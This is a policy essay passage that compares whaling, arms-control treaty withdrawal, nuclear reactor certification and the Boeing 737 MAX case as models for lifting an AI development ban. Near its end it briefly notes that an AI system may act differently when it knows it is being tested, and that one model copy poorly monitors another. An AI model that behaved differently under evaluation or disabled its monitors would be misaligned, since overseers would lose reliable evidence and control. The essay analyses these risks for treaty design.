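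The other view is that the commission did its job. A letter in The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate* asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the commission, and doubted that his committee's simulations had convinced anyone outside it. Paragraph 10(e) obliges members only to "consider" a change. The commission has also been at least partly open about its non-scientific reasons. In *The 'moratorium'*, it lists "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" alongside scientific uncertainty among the factors behind the 1982 decision. After the Soviet fraud, a catch limit without inspectors would have been worth little.

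Each side is partly right about the history. The demand for inspectors was reasonable in 1994, and a government that had no objection to whaling could have made it. But governments that opposed all whaling had good reason to block an agreement on inspection, and a quarter of the votes was enough to do so. The voting record doesn't show which members wanted a better scheme and which wanted none. The commission was probably wrong to keep the ban if the only test was whether some stocks could sustain a small hunt, but not if members were entitled to weigh cruelty and cheating.

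### What an AI treaty would have to settle in advance

A treaty could avoid much of this dispute by listing which reasons count for keeping a ban in place. If governments intend to keep an AI ban because of mass unemployment, or because they think people should not build such systems at all, they could write those reasons into the exit criteria. A finding that the systems are controllable would then not be enough to lift the ban. But listing the reasons could also make a treaty harder to adopt. Countries that wanted a pause and countries that wanted whaling to end could both vote for paragraph 10(e), and more explicit wording might have lost two or three votes, enough to defeat it.

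The treaty should also specify what happens after a favourable finding. Governments could meet a duty to "consider" lifting the ban without doing anything, so the treaty could instead provide that a certifier's finding takes effect after six months unless a specified majority rejects it. The whaling commission uses a milder version of this rule for aboriginal hunting. Since 2018, its rules have extended catch limits for six years at a time if the Scientific Committee advises that they will not harm the stock, no country that relies on the hunt asks for a change, and the commission confirms that the hunt is the same as before. The first renewal, in 2024, passed by consensus on a subject that had divided members for years. But continuing a small hunt is much less contentious than reopening a banned industry.

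Enforcement rules need a deadline and someone responsible for writing them. The International Whaling Commission accepted the science in 1994 but left inspection to negotiations that any large minority could stall. An AI treaty could require members to agree on monitoring before the ban begins, since they need it to enforce the ban anyway. Alternatively, it could let a technical body write the rules if members fail to agree.

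The hardest choice is whether to let members object to an AI ban and opt out of it. A treaty that did so would bind only the countries that wanted the ban. Removing the right to object might not bind the others either, because they could leave the treaty, as Norway and Japan might have done in the 1980s if they had been unable to object to the whaling moratorium. A small council such as the one Scher and colleagues propose would need fewer governments to agree, but it would depend more on each of them staying.

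### Where whales and AI differ

If the commission allowed too much whaling, the stock would shrink over years, surveys would detect the decline, and members could return the catch limit to zero. The catch procedure relies on this chance to correct mistakes as new data arrive. That approach could work for an AI permission that a regulator can revoke, but not for publishing a powerful model's files, because publication can't be reversed.

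Whales are fairly easy to count, although observers on ships miss many of them. Scientists on both sides of the whaling dispute accept population size as the right measure, and they could agree on a formula that converts it into a catch limit. Developing the formula still took eight years. AI researchers have no comparable measure of whether a system will stay under control, and a formula would be of little use without one.

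The biggest difference between the two bans is how many countries have something to gain from lifting them. Three countries hunt whales commercially, and the other members give up almost nothing by keeping the ban. Many governments expect large economic and military gains from AI, so far more of them would press to lift a ban or leave it. Defection from an AI ban would also be much more dangerous. Norway can kill several hundred minke whales a year without undoing other countries' protection of whales elsewhere, but one country that built an uncontrollable AI system could defeat the purpose of the ban for all the others.

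## One state declaring on its own that the conditions are met

A government bound by an AI ban might conclude before the certifier does that the systems are safe, or it might just want to resume development. It could withdraw under the treaty's rules. It could stay in the treaty, announce that the exit criteria were met and start building, which amounts to certifying itself. Or it could resume in secret while claiming to comply. Unlike secret resumption, which is always unlawful, withdrawal is often lawful, but other governments may care more about how much warning they get than about the law.

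### What treaty law allows

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, agreed in 1969, supplies rules where a treaty has none of its own. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Article 54 allows a state to leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties that don't mention ending or leaving. A state can leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

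Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A government that cited a breakthrough in AI safety as such a change would probably lose, because parties that write exit criteria into a treaty have foreseen that breakthrough. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Hungary, which had cited advances in environmental knowledge, among other things, to get out of a treaty on building dams on the Danube. The court held that such advances were not completely unforeseen.

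Finke thinks Article 62 would more likely apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. That is a better argument, but negotiators would surely discuss the possibility, so they would have foreseen it too.

A state relying on Article 62 must notify the others and normally wait three months for objections. If another party objects and they cannot settle the matter within a year, either side can start conciliation, which produces a non-binding report. Several generations of AI models could easily be trained before the dispute ends.

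A state that certifies itself has even less support in law. If the treaty assigns a certifier to decide whether the conditions are met, a state that resumes development without that decision violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties calls this a material breach. Any other party may then suspend the treaty for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind, and an AI ban would probably qualify. One government's mistaken declaration could therefore allow every other party to suspend the ban lawfully. If the treaty names no certifier, a breach is harder to prove, because each government can claim to be applying the criteria as it reads them.

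### The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. It had no time limit, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. In the diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States stated that other states and groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles. It did not claim that the treaty had achieved its purpose, and it did not have to, because the withdrawal clause let the departing state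 alone judge whether leaving was justified.

Russia did not dispute the United States' right to withdraw. In a statement included in Lavrov (2001), *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*, President Vladimir Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russian security, because Russia had long been able to get past missile defences. He also said Russia had refused persistent American proposals to leave the treaty together. The United States still had to observe the treaty during the notice period, so it could not conduct the prohibited missile tests for six months, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Bush notifies Russia he is scuttling 1972 arms control treaty*.

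The day after the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty that had never come into force. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the withdrawal. Russia could delay its response because it already had enough warheads to overwhelm any defence the United States was likely to build. A government whose rival resumed AI development might have no comparable safeguard, and would feel more pressure to respond at once.

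### North Korea's disputed exit

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a similar clause, which requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea joined in 1985. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects members' nuclear sites, demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced its withdrawal on 12 March. In June, with one day of the notice period left, it "suspended the effectuation" of that withdrawal, as quoted by the IAEA.

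On 10 January 2003 North Korea revived its old notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and argued that it needed to wait only one more day (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). The inspectors it had ordered out had already left on 31 December 2002 (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). North Korea also said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons "at this stage". It tested one in 2006 and another in 2009, and the Security Council imposed sanctions (International Peace Institute 2010).

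The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not provide for pausing one, so North Korea's calculation of its notice period looks wrong. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* reports the general view that the exit took effect in April 2003, after a new three-month notice period. But the governments that keep the treaty's official records never confirmed this, and Finke reports that many members do not recognise the withdrawal.

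An AI treaty could prevent this dispute by making a withdrawal notice void once it is suspended. It could also forbid a state from leaving while inspectors are investigating it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers a rough precedent, since it keeps a state involved in an armed conflict bound until the conflict ends. Clearer rules might not have stopped North Korea, which accepted years of sanctions to keep its weapons, but other governments would have known sooner whether it was still legally bound.

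### When one declaration leads the other state to resume

Whether a second state follows the first depends on what it expects to gain by following and to lose by waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for two states. Some of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the model, each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but if it wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the researchers base on expert surveys.

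A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs both states C, measured on the same scale, so C = 3 means that it would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. If a state wins with probability P, its expected payoff is

P × [s − (1 − s) × C] + (1 − P) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own system is safe if that state wins, and r is the chance that its rival's system is safe if the rival wins. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

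The table applies this formula to two equally capable states, with W = 1 and moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible (0.2 on the model's scale). If one state races while its rival pauses, the racing state wins 68% of the time instead of 50%.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff if C = 0.5 | Payoff if C = 1.5 | Payoff if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
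| Resumes | Pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Pauses | Resumes | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Resumes | Resumes | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

At C = 1.5, neither state wants to resume while the other pauses, because resuming alone gives it a payoff of 0.42 and pausing together gives it 0.50. But if one does resume, the other gets 0.20 by following and only 0.17 by continuing to pause, so it follows. One government's declaration can therefore start a race that neither wanted. This holds for C between about 0.76 and 2.16. Above 2.16, a state does better to keep pausing even if its rival resumes, because joining in adds more danger than advantage. Below 0.76, each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

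The low-cost case also helps explain why a government might cheat in secret. At C = 0.5, a state gets 0.50 under the ban, 0.35 if it resumes openly and provokes its rival, and 0.53 if it can hide what it is doing. Heavy penalties for leaving openly could encourage secret cheating unless inspectors have a good chance of detecting it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept a large weapons programme for years, which Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992.

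The two thresholds are sensitive to the other numbers in the model. If the loser still received 30% of the winner's benefit, they would fall from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 0.23 and 1.22, so a credible promise to share the gains would make a ban easier to keep. More certainty that superintelligence is possible would make a ban harder to keep. Halving the uncertainty in the model raises the upper threshold from 2.16 to almost 9. Recent progress in AI has probably made governments more certain.

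If one state is ahead, its declaration is much more likely than the other's to end the ban for both. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both states made the same choice. If the leader resumed, the follower would keep pausing only if C were above 3.6, whereas the leader would keep pausing after the follower resumed as long as C were above 0.7.

### What the model leaves out

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real governments make a series of moves, face more than one rival, and may disagree about the cost of losing control. The possible disagreement matters most here, because a government that declares AI safe presumably thinks the risk is lower than others do. If it put the risk from its own system at 5% instead of 15% and expected the same gain in speed, it would do better by resuming alone even at C = 3, with a payoff of 0.54 compared with 0.50.

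Pausing is also more attractive in the model than it would be under a real ban. When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins safely, so each can expect half a win. Under a real ban, nobody wins until the ban ends, which might be decades later. If the delay reduced the value of a joint pause from 0.50 to 0.40, C would have to exceed about 1.7, instead of 0.76, for a state to prefer pausing alongside its rival.

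Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium easier to sustain. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Public concern has grown, but Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 also points the other way. Roll Call reported that he said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". In the model's terms, he was claiming that W is close to 1. *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he also compared people who warn about AI to people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone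 in 12 years. He apparently thinks the expected harm is small. In the model, a state with a large lead would pause if its rival also did, because it could expect to win anyway. But a leader who wants the prize soon has little reason to accept a real ban, or to wait for a certifier's permission to leave one.

### Safeguards against the strongest state

A treaty can provide that only a collective finding ends the ban. This prevents the most optimistic government from deciding for everyone. If ten governments could each act on their own finding, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that AI was safe, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would make that mistake. If ending the ban required a majority, the chance of a mistaken decision would be about three in a million, though governments that relied on the same evidence would not make mistakes independently.

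The strongest state can get round this rule by withdrawing, and it may also be able to obstruct enforcement while remaining in the treaty. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on the Executive Council. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, unless the accused government had to abstain. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and giving both countries all the information the treaty's technical body collects.

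Notice periods give everyone else time to respond. Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months, while Finke recommends four. He imagines a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest such project so far took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site is expected to take 12. Members therefore need to be free of the treaty within about four months to stay ahead.

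That reasoning works for a member reacting to an outsider, but it gives too little protection when the leading member leaves. The leader already has data centers and could begin training the day its notice expires. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so China could not catch up in four months even if it could start work immediately. Twelve months would give diplomats more time, but the leader could spend the whole period preparing too.

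Scher and colleagues would require a departing state, during the notice period, to hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It would also have to help the other states certify that it could no longer build dangerous AI. They know of no earlier treaty that goes so far. A country that leaves because it fears inspections or objects to the cost might comply, but one that leaves to build superintelligence would be giving up the means to do so, and if it were powerful it would probably refuse.

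If a state refused, the others would normally start with measures such as trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort against a state that seems to be developing superintelligence, the draft allows "protective actions" such as cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. A state could still face these after leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify them as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many lawyers would dispute that a country may strike another to prevent a future AI system. Threats to take such actions against the United States or China would also be hard to believe, because both have nuclear weapons.

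Hardware controls might work better than threats. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. If these controls were tamper-proof, they would work even against the strongest state. But that state would have to accept them in advance, and it could later try to make chips that lack them.

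Sanctions can also return automatically, an arrangement called snapback. The Security Council lifted most of its sanctions on Iran after a 2015 deal that limited the country's nuclear programme. If a participant in the deal reported serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

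Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned a month after the trigger. Iran, Russia and China said that this had no legal effect. The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal two years earlier.

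An AI treaty could use the same rule to restore trade restrictions, or an earlier computation limit, after a violation. A veto could not then block their return, but other countries might still be unwilling to enforce them against a powerful state such as the United States. Many would hesitate to cut themselves off from the American economy, and American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Other countries have some leverage, since a Dutch company makes the machines needed to manufacture those chips and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and would be reluctant to enforce restrictions against it.

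### The case for letting a state leave

Despite these weaknesses, there are reasons not to forbid withdrawal altogether. Finke warns that governments are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. A democratic government would also find it hard to justify letting foreign officials decide indefinitely what its own citizens may build. An open exit at least gives other countries notice, unlike a secret programme.

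A serious rival outside the treaty is a stronger reason to leave. Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly for this case, and would omit it if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. But an outsider's progress doesn't make the technology safer. If losing control would be harmful enough, joining the race makes a state worse off even if its rival won't stop, so members might do better to pressure the outsider together.

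The remaining argument for letting one state decide alone is that a certifier might never find that the conditions are met, as has happened with California's ban on nuclear plants. Iceland's whaling reservation guarded against a similar delay. An AI treaty could set a deadline for the certifier to rule on an application, and let a member give notice of withdrawal if the certifier missed it. The countdown would have to pause whenever the applicant withheld evidence or refused an inspection. Otherwise, a powerful state could cause the delay and then use it as grounds to leave.

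## Nuclear reactor design certification as a model

An AI treaty might set a deadline for the certifier, but a deadline is useful only if the certifier has a procedure it can finish in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most detailed procedures of this kind. American law forbids anyone to build or run a power reactor without a licence, so reactors are in effect under a permanent ban that the NRC eases one plant at a time.

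Since 1989 a company has also been able to get a standard reactor design certified before anyone chooses a site. The NRC (2007) says it created this route, Part 52 of its regulations, to settle safety questions early and make plants safer through standardisation. NuScale Power, an Oregon company, was the first to get a small modular reactor (one small enough to build in a factory and install in groups) certified this way, which took just over six years.

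### From first talks to the staff's safety report

Certification usually begins before the developer applies. The developer describes its plans, and the NRC's staff explain how they expect to apply rules that date from older reactors. Neither side has to prove anything at this stage. NuScale, for example, wanted six operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room, but the regulations made no provision for more than two per room. According to the rule that certified the design (NRC, 2023), NuScale wrote to the agency about this in September 2015, and the agency eventually agreed.

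The developer bears the burden of proof once it applies. eCFR's *Standard Design Certifications* requires the application to contain enough detail for the NRC to "reach a final conclusion on all safety questions". The application includes a safety analysis of the whole plant, an estimate of how likely accidents are, and a list of tests for checking whether a finished plant matches the design. NuScale applied on December 31, 2016, and the NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing it.

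The staff then send questions, and the developer responds with more analysis, more tests or a changed design. The staff can withhold approval for lack of information alone, without showing that anything is dangerous. They also run their own calculations and watch some of the tests. After early test results, NuScale raised the water level in the pool around its reactors and the pressure that the reactors' steel containers could withstand.

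The staff nearly missed one problem. NuScale's steam generators boil water inside coiled tubes, where the flow can surge back and forth. In an early version of its application, NuScale stated that a device at the mouth of each tube ruled this out. In a later version it claimed only that the device kept the surges within acceptable limits, and in the next that the device made them less likely. The staff relied on the first two statements and noticed the gaps only after issuing an advanced version of their findings. NuScale had tested the device only with water flowing forwards. If the device broke, it could damage several tubes and interfere with the systems that cool the reactor core.

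The staff issued their safety evaluation report in August 2020 with the steam generator question still open. Two other open questions concerned radiation passing through openings in a shielding wall and leaks from a system that monitors gases after an accident. The NRC left all three out of the certification, so the first company to apply for a plant of this design would have to resolve them. This approach keeps a problem with one wall from delaying the whole design. The NRC also called the steam generator problem isolated, which is harder to accept because it could damage core cooling.

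### The committee, the public rule and finality

The NRC cannot certify a design until it has a report from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a statutory body of up to 15 experts. The committee writes directly to the commissioners, and its letters are public. It doesn't have to prove that a design is unsafe, and it has no veto.

In NuScale's case, committee members pressed the company about boron, which operators dissolve in cooling water to slow the nuclear reaction. During an accident, steam would leave the boron behind and condense into boron-free water, which could flow back into the core and restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design, and the staff checked the result with their own calculations. The committee sent its final letter in July 2020.

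The NRC then proposes the certification as a regulation, and anyone may comment. The agency must find "reasonable assurance" that the design complies with the law, and it must answer significant objections. For NuScale, it published a proposal in July 2021, took comments for 105 days, and issued the final rule in January 2023.

The public record shows that the approval involved a lot of judgement. NuScale asked for 17 exemptions from existing rules and got all of them. Several of the rules assumed pumps and emergency generators that its design does without, though a sceptic might still see the 17 approvals as a sign that the regulator was too compliant. One rule requires control rods to keep a reactor reliably shut down even if one rod sticks. NuScale's analysis found that its reactor could sometimes start up again, at less than 10% of full power, which the cooling system could handle. The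 NRC verified this and granted the exemption.

In September 2020 someone used the agency's internal dissent procedure to challenge its analysis of how the reactor building would withstand an earthquake. A review panel and a senior official rejected the objection. On appeal, the agency's top manager ordered the staff to document their reasoning better, which they did without changing their conclusion.

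After certification, the burden of proof shifts to the NRC. To change the approved design, it must show in a new rulemaking that the change meets one of seven listed conditions, such as being necessary for adequate protection of the public or correcting a material error. People who oppose a particular plant can't use its licensing process to challenge the certified design (Fortune, 2023). This protection lasts 40 years, up from 15 before the NRC amended the rule in 2025. To build the design, a utility still needs a licence for its site, and state bans on new plants still apply. The NRC must also find that the finished plant passes the listed tests before it can operate.

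Nobody has built the certified design. NuScale had already switched to a version producing 77 megawatts per reactor instead of 50. Its first customer, a group of utilities in Utah and nearby states, chose the larger version and then cancelled the project in November 2023 as costs rose. In May 2025, 22 months after accepting the application, the NRC gave the larger version a standard design approval, which the staff can issue without a public rulemaking. This approval binds the staff in later reviews but not the commissioners or hearing judges, so NuScale got a faster decision but less protection against having the design questioned again.

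The agency might also have certified the first design sooner without making the technical review less thorough. Its staff took about 41 months to review the design after accepting the application, and the agency then took another 29 months to turn their report into a rule.

### Safety goals and accident frequencies

The "reasonable assurance" standard is qualitative, but in 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals as policy. One is that, for people living near a plant, the risk of dying in a nuclear accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal came to 5 in 10 million a year. The NRC also uses a simpler target for the plant itself, that severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A hundred reactors that just met this target would have about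 one such accident a century.

Engineers can't observe a reactor for 10,000 years, so they estimate the frequency of accidents with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident and trace which safety systems would then have to fail. If several systems must all fail, they multiply the probabilities of failure. They then add up the frequencies of all the routes to an accident.

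Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two diesel generators that each fail 2% of the time, and a steam-driven pump that fails 5% of the time. The core is damaged only if all three fail:

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000001 a year

That is once in a million years if the failures are independent. But both generators might share bad fuel or a careless mechanic. If 10% of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both is 0.002 from shared causes plus 0.018 × 0.018 from separate ones, or about 0.0023 instead of 0.0004. The accident then happens about 5.8 times in a million years. If the plant had 20 such routes to an accident, it would easily meet the NRC's target assuming independent failures, but narrowly miss it once shared causes were included.

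These safety goals are not binding, but they influence decisions. Reviewers traditionally assume that any one active part may fail, and check that the plant would stay safe. NuScale did not want to apply this test to a new kind of valve that keeps the emergency cooling system from opening too early. In July 2019 the commissioners told the staff to leave the valve's failure out of their accident review, and cited the goals as a reason. The valve's reliability had to be estimated without a long operating history.

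NuScale estimated that faults inside one operating reactor would damage its core about 3 times in 10 billion years. The reliability of such a low estimate depends on how complete the list of possible accidents behind it is. NuScale's accident analysis did not include a broken flow device causing several steam generator tubes to fail, the problem the staff noticed late.

### Where AI differs

Reactor engineers know the physics of their machines and have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. AI developers have no comparable failure rates, and testing alone is a slow way to get them. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real use, and an AI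 system, unlike a valve, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Shared causes of failure are also a bigger problem for AI than for reactors. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, so using one copy to monitor another is like backing up a generator with one that has the same defect. A different model trained on similar data may be only a slightly better monitor. A risk assessment could still help with the ordinary equipment around an AI system, such as power cut-offs and network barriers, but only if the system could not disable that equipment.

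A certified reactor has a fixed design, whereas developers retrain AI models, connect them to new tools and give them new instructions, any of which can change what they do. Part 52 offers a partial answer by dividing a reactor design into two tiers. A plant's owner can make many changes to the less important tier without prior approval, as long as it keeps records, while changes to the certified tier need the NRC's permission. An AI certificate could likewise cover one trained model with specified tools and uses, and require new approval for retraining or internet access. It would be hard to tell which changes are minor, since a small amount of extra training can alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

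Approving one design at a time is the most useful part of the nuclear model. The NRC never had to decide whether reactors in general were safe, and an AI certifier could likewise examine a single system without deciding whether general autonomous AI as a whole is safe. The certifier could also copy the second review by outside experts and the public record, including dissents. The public could then see which questions remained open, as it can with NuScale's steam generators, though some evidence about AI would be too dangerous to publish.

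Forty years is too long for an AI certificate to stay final. Nuclear developers need some assurance that the rules won't change after they have spent billions on a plant, and reactor physics won't change in that time. Knowledge about AI changes within months, so an AI certificate should lapse without new evidence, much as the whaling scientists' catch limits fall to zero without new surveys. A six-year review would also be far too slow.

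### Deadlines, independence and the 2025–26 changes

On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the NRC's rules. In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), he accused the agency of guarding against the most remote risks without proper regard for the downsides of doing so, and noted that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. This is a complaint about wrongful retention, and the six years spent on one design give it some support. But weak demand from utilities and rising costs, like those that ended NuScale's first project, also held reactors back.

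The order requires a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on one to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. The NRC can pause a deadline only for failures by the applicant.

The NRC can still refuse an application at the end of 18 months, but reviewers with unanswered questions would be under pressure to approve the design and leave the questions for later. NuScale did not correct its claims about the steam generators until June 2020, 39 months after the NRC accepted the application. If an AI certifier has a deadline, it should therefore have to refuse any application whose evidence is still incomplete by then.

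The order also cuts the advisory committee to the minimum the law requires and tells it to concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. In November 2026, the NRC announced a rule to do this, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, welcomes the rule on behalf of investors and reports that the committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals, saving an estimated 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel for each one.

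Ending the committee's review of routine renewals is defensible, since those plants have run for decades. The requirement that it get the commissioners' approval before starting its own general safety studies is more worrying, because outside reviewers who can study only what the agency approves are less likely to find what the agency has missed.

The commissioners have also become less independent of the president. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant regulations to the White House for review. The May order then required the NRC to rewrite its rules with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting programme. By law, commissioners serve fixed terms, and the president can remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher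 Hanson, who said the dismissal was without cause and contrary to law. Fixed terms and limits on removal would protect an AI certifier only if someone enforced them.

Some of the changes are older than Trump's order. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to create a licensing route for reactors of any type, and that route, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* describes it as optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than the older routes, which remain available. Developers can rely more on risk analysis and less on rules written for conventional reactors. That suits unfamiliar designs, but it also gives more weight to risk estimates, which are hardest to check when a design has no operating history. Gayed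 reports that the NRC had received no Part 53 applications by November, so the route is untested.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its rules for licensing and overseeing reactors, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A companion proposal would keep the numerical limits on radiation doses but drop the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", as Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) explains. In October the agency finalized a rule that starts contested hearings before the staff complete their review and aims to end most of them within about a year (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). Opponents may then have to argue about a design that the staff are still questioning.

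Another October rule lets developers support an application with results from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has tested. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one, and that the NRC will still evaluate safety itself. Reusing good data is sensible, but the Energy Department promotes nuclear power, and Congress created the NRC in 1974 so that one agency would no longer both promote and regulate reactors. Trump's order goes further than the rule and calls for the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy Department or the military has already addressed. An AI certifier that accepted another body's tests on those terms would be no more independent than that body.

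## Letting developers certify themselves: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' own staff make safety findings on its behalf. This practice contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Governments then grounded the plane around the world, and regulators had to decide when it was safe to fly again.

### What company staff may certify

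An airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA issues the type certificate itself, but company employees can make many of the findings behind it, for example that a part or a test result meets a particular regulation. They can also issue airworthiness certificates as planes leave the factory.

Boeing pays the employees who do this work. Under an older system, the FAA appointed them individually. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, under which it authorises a company, and the company selects and manages the staff. An engineer might therefore have to tell his own managers, on the government's behalf, that their design does not comply.

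The FAA had practical reasons to delegate certification work. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Most other aviation authorities also delegate, because it gives them access to expertise they lack, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators conducted that inquiry. Delegation also had a good record before the MAX. In the decade or so before the inquiry, one passenger had died in a US airline accident.

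### How MCAS passed certification

The MAX is an updated version of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed turns. It activated only if the plane was both turning hard and flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the turning force was not a useful signal, so the angle became the only trigger. The limit also rose to 2.5 degrees each time MCAS activated. The plane has two sensors that measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any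 flight. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

Whether MCAS could rely on one sensor depended on how dangerous a failure would be. Under US guidance, a "major" failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours and a "catastrophic" one only once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. If it had rated the failure catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and he described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

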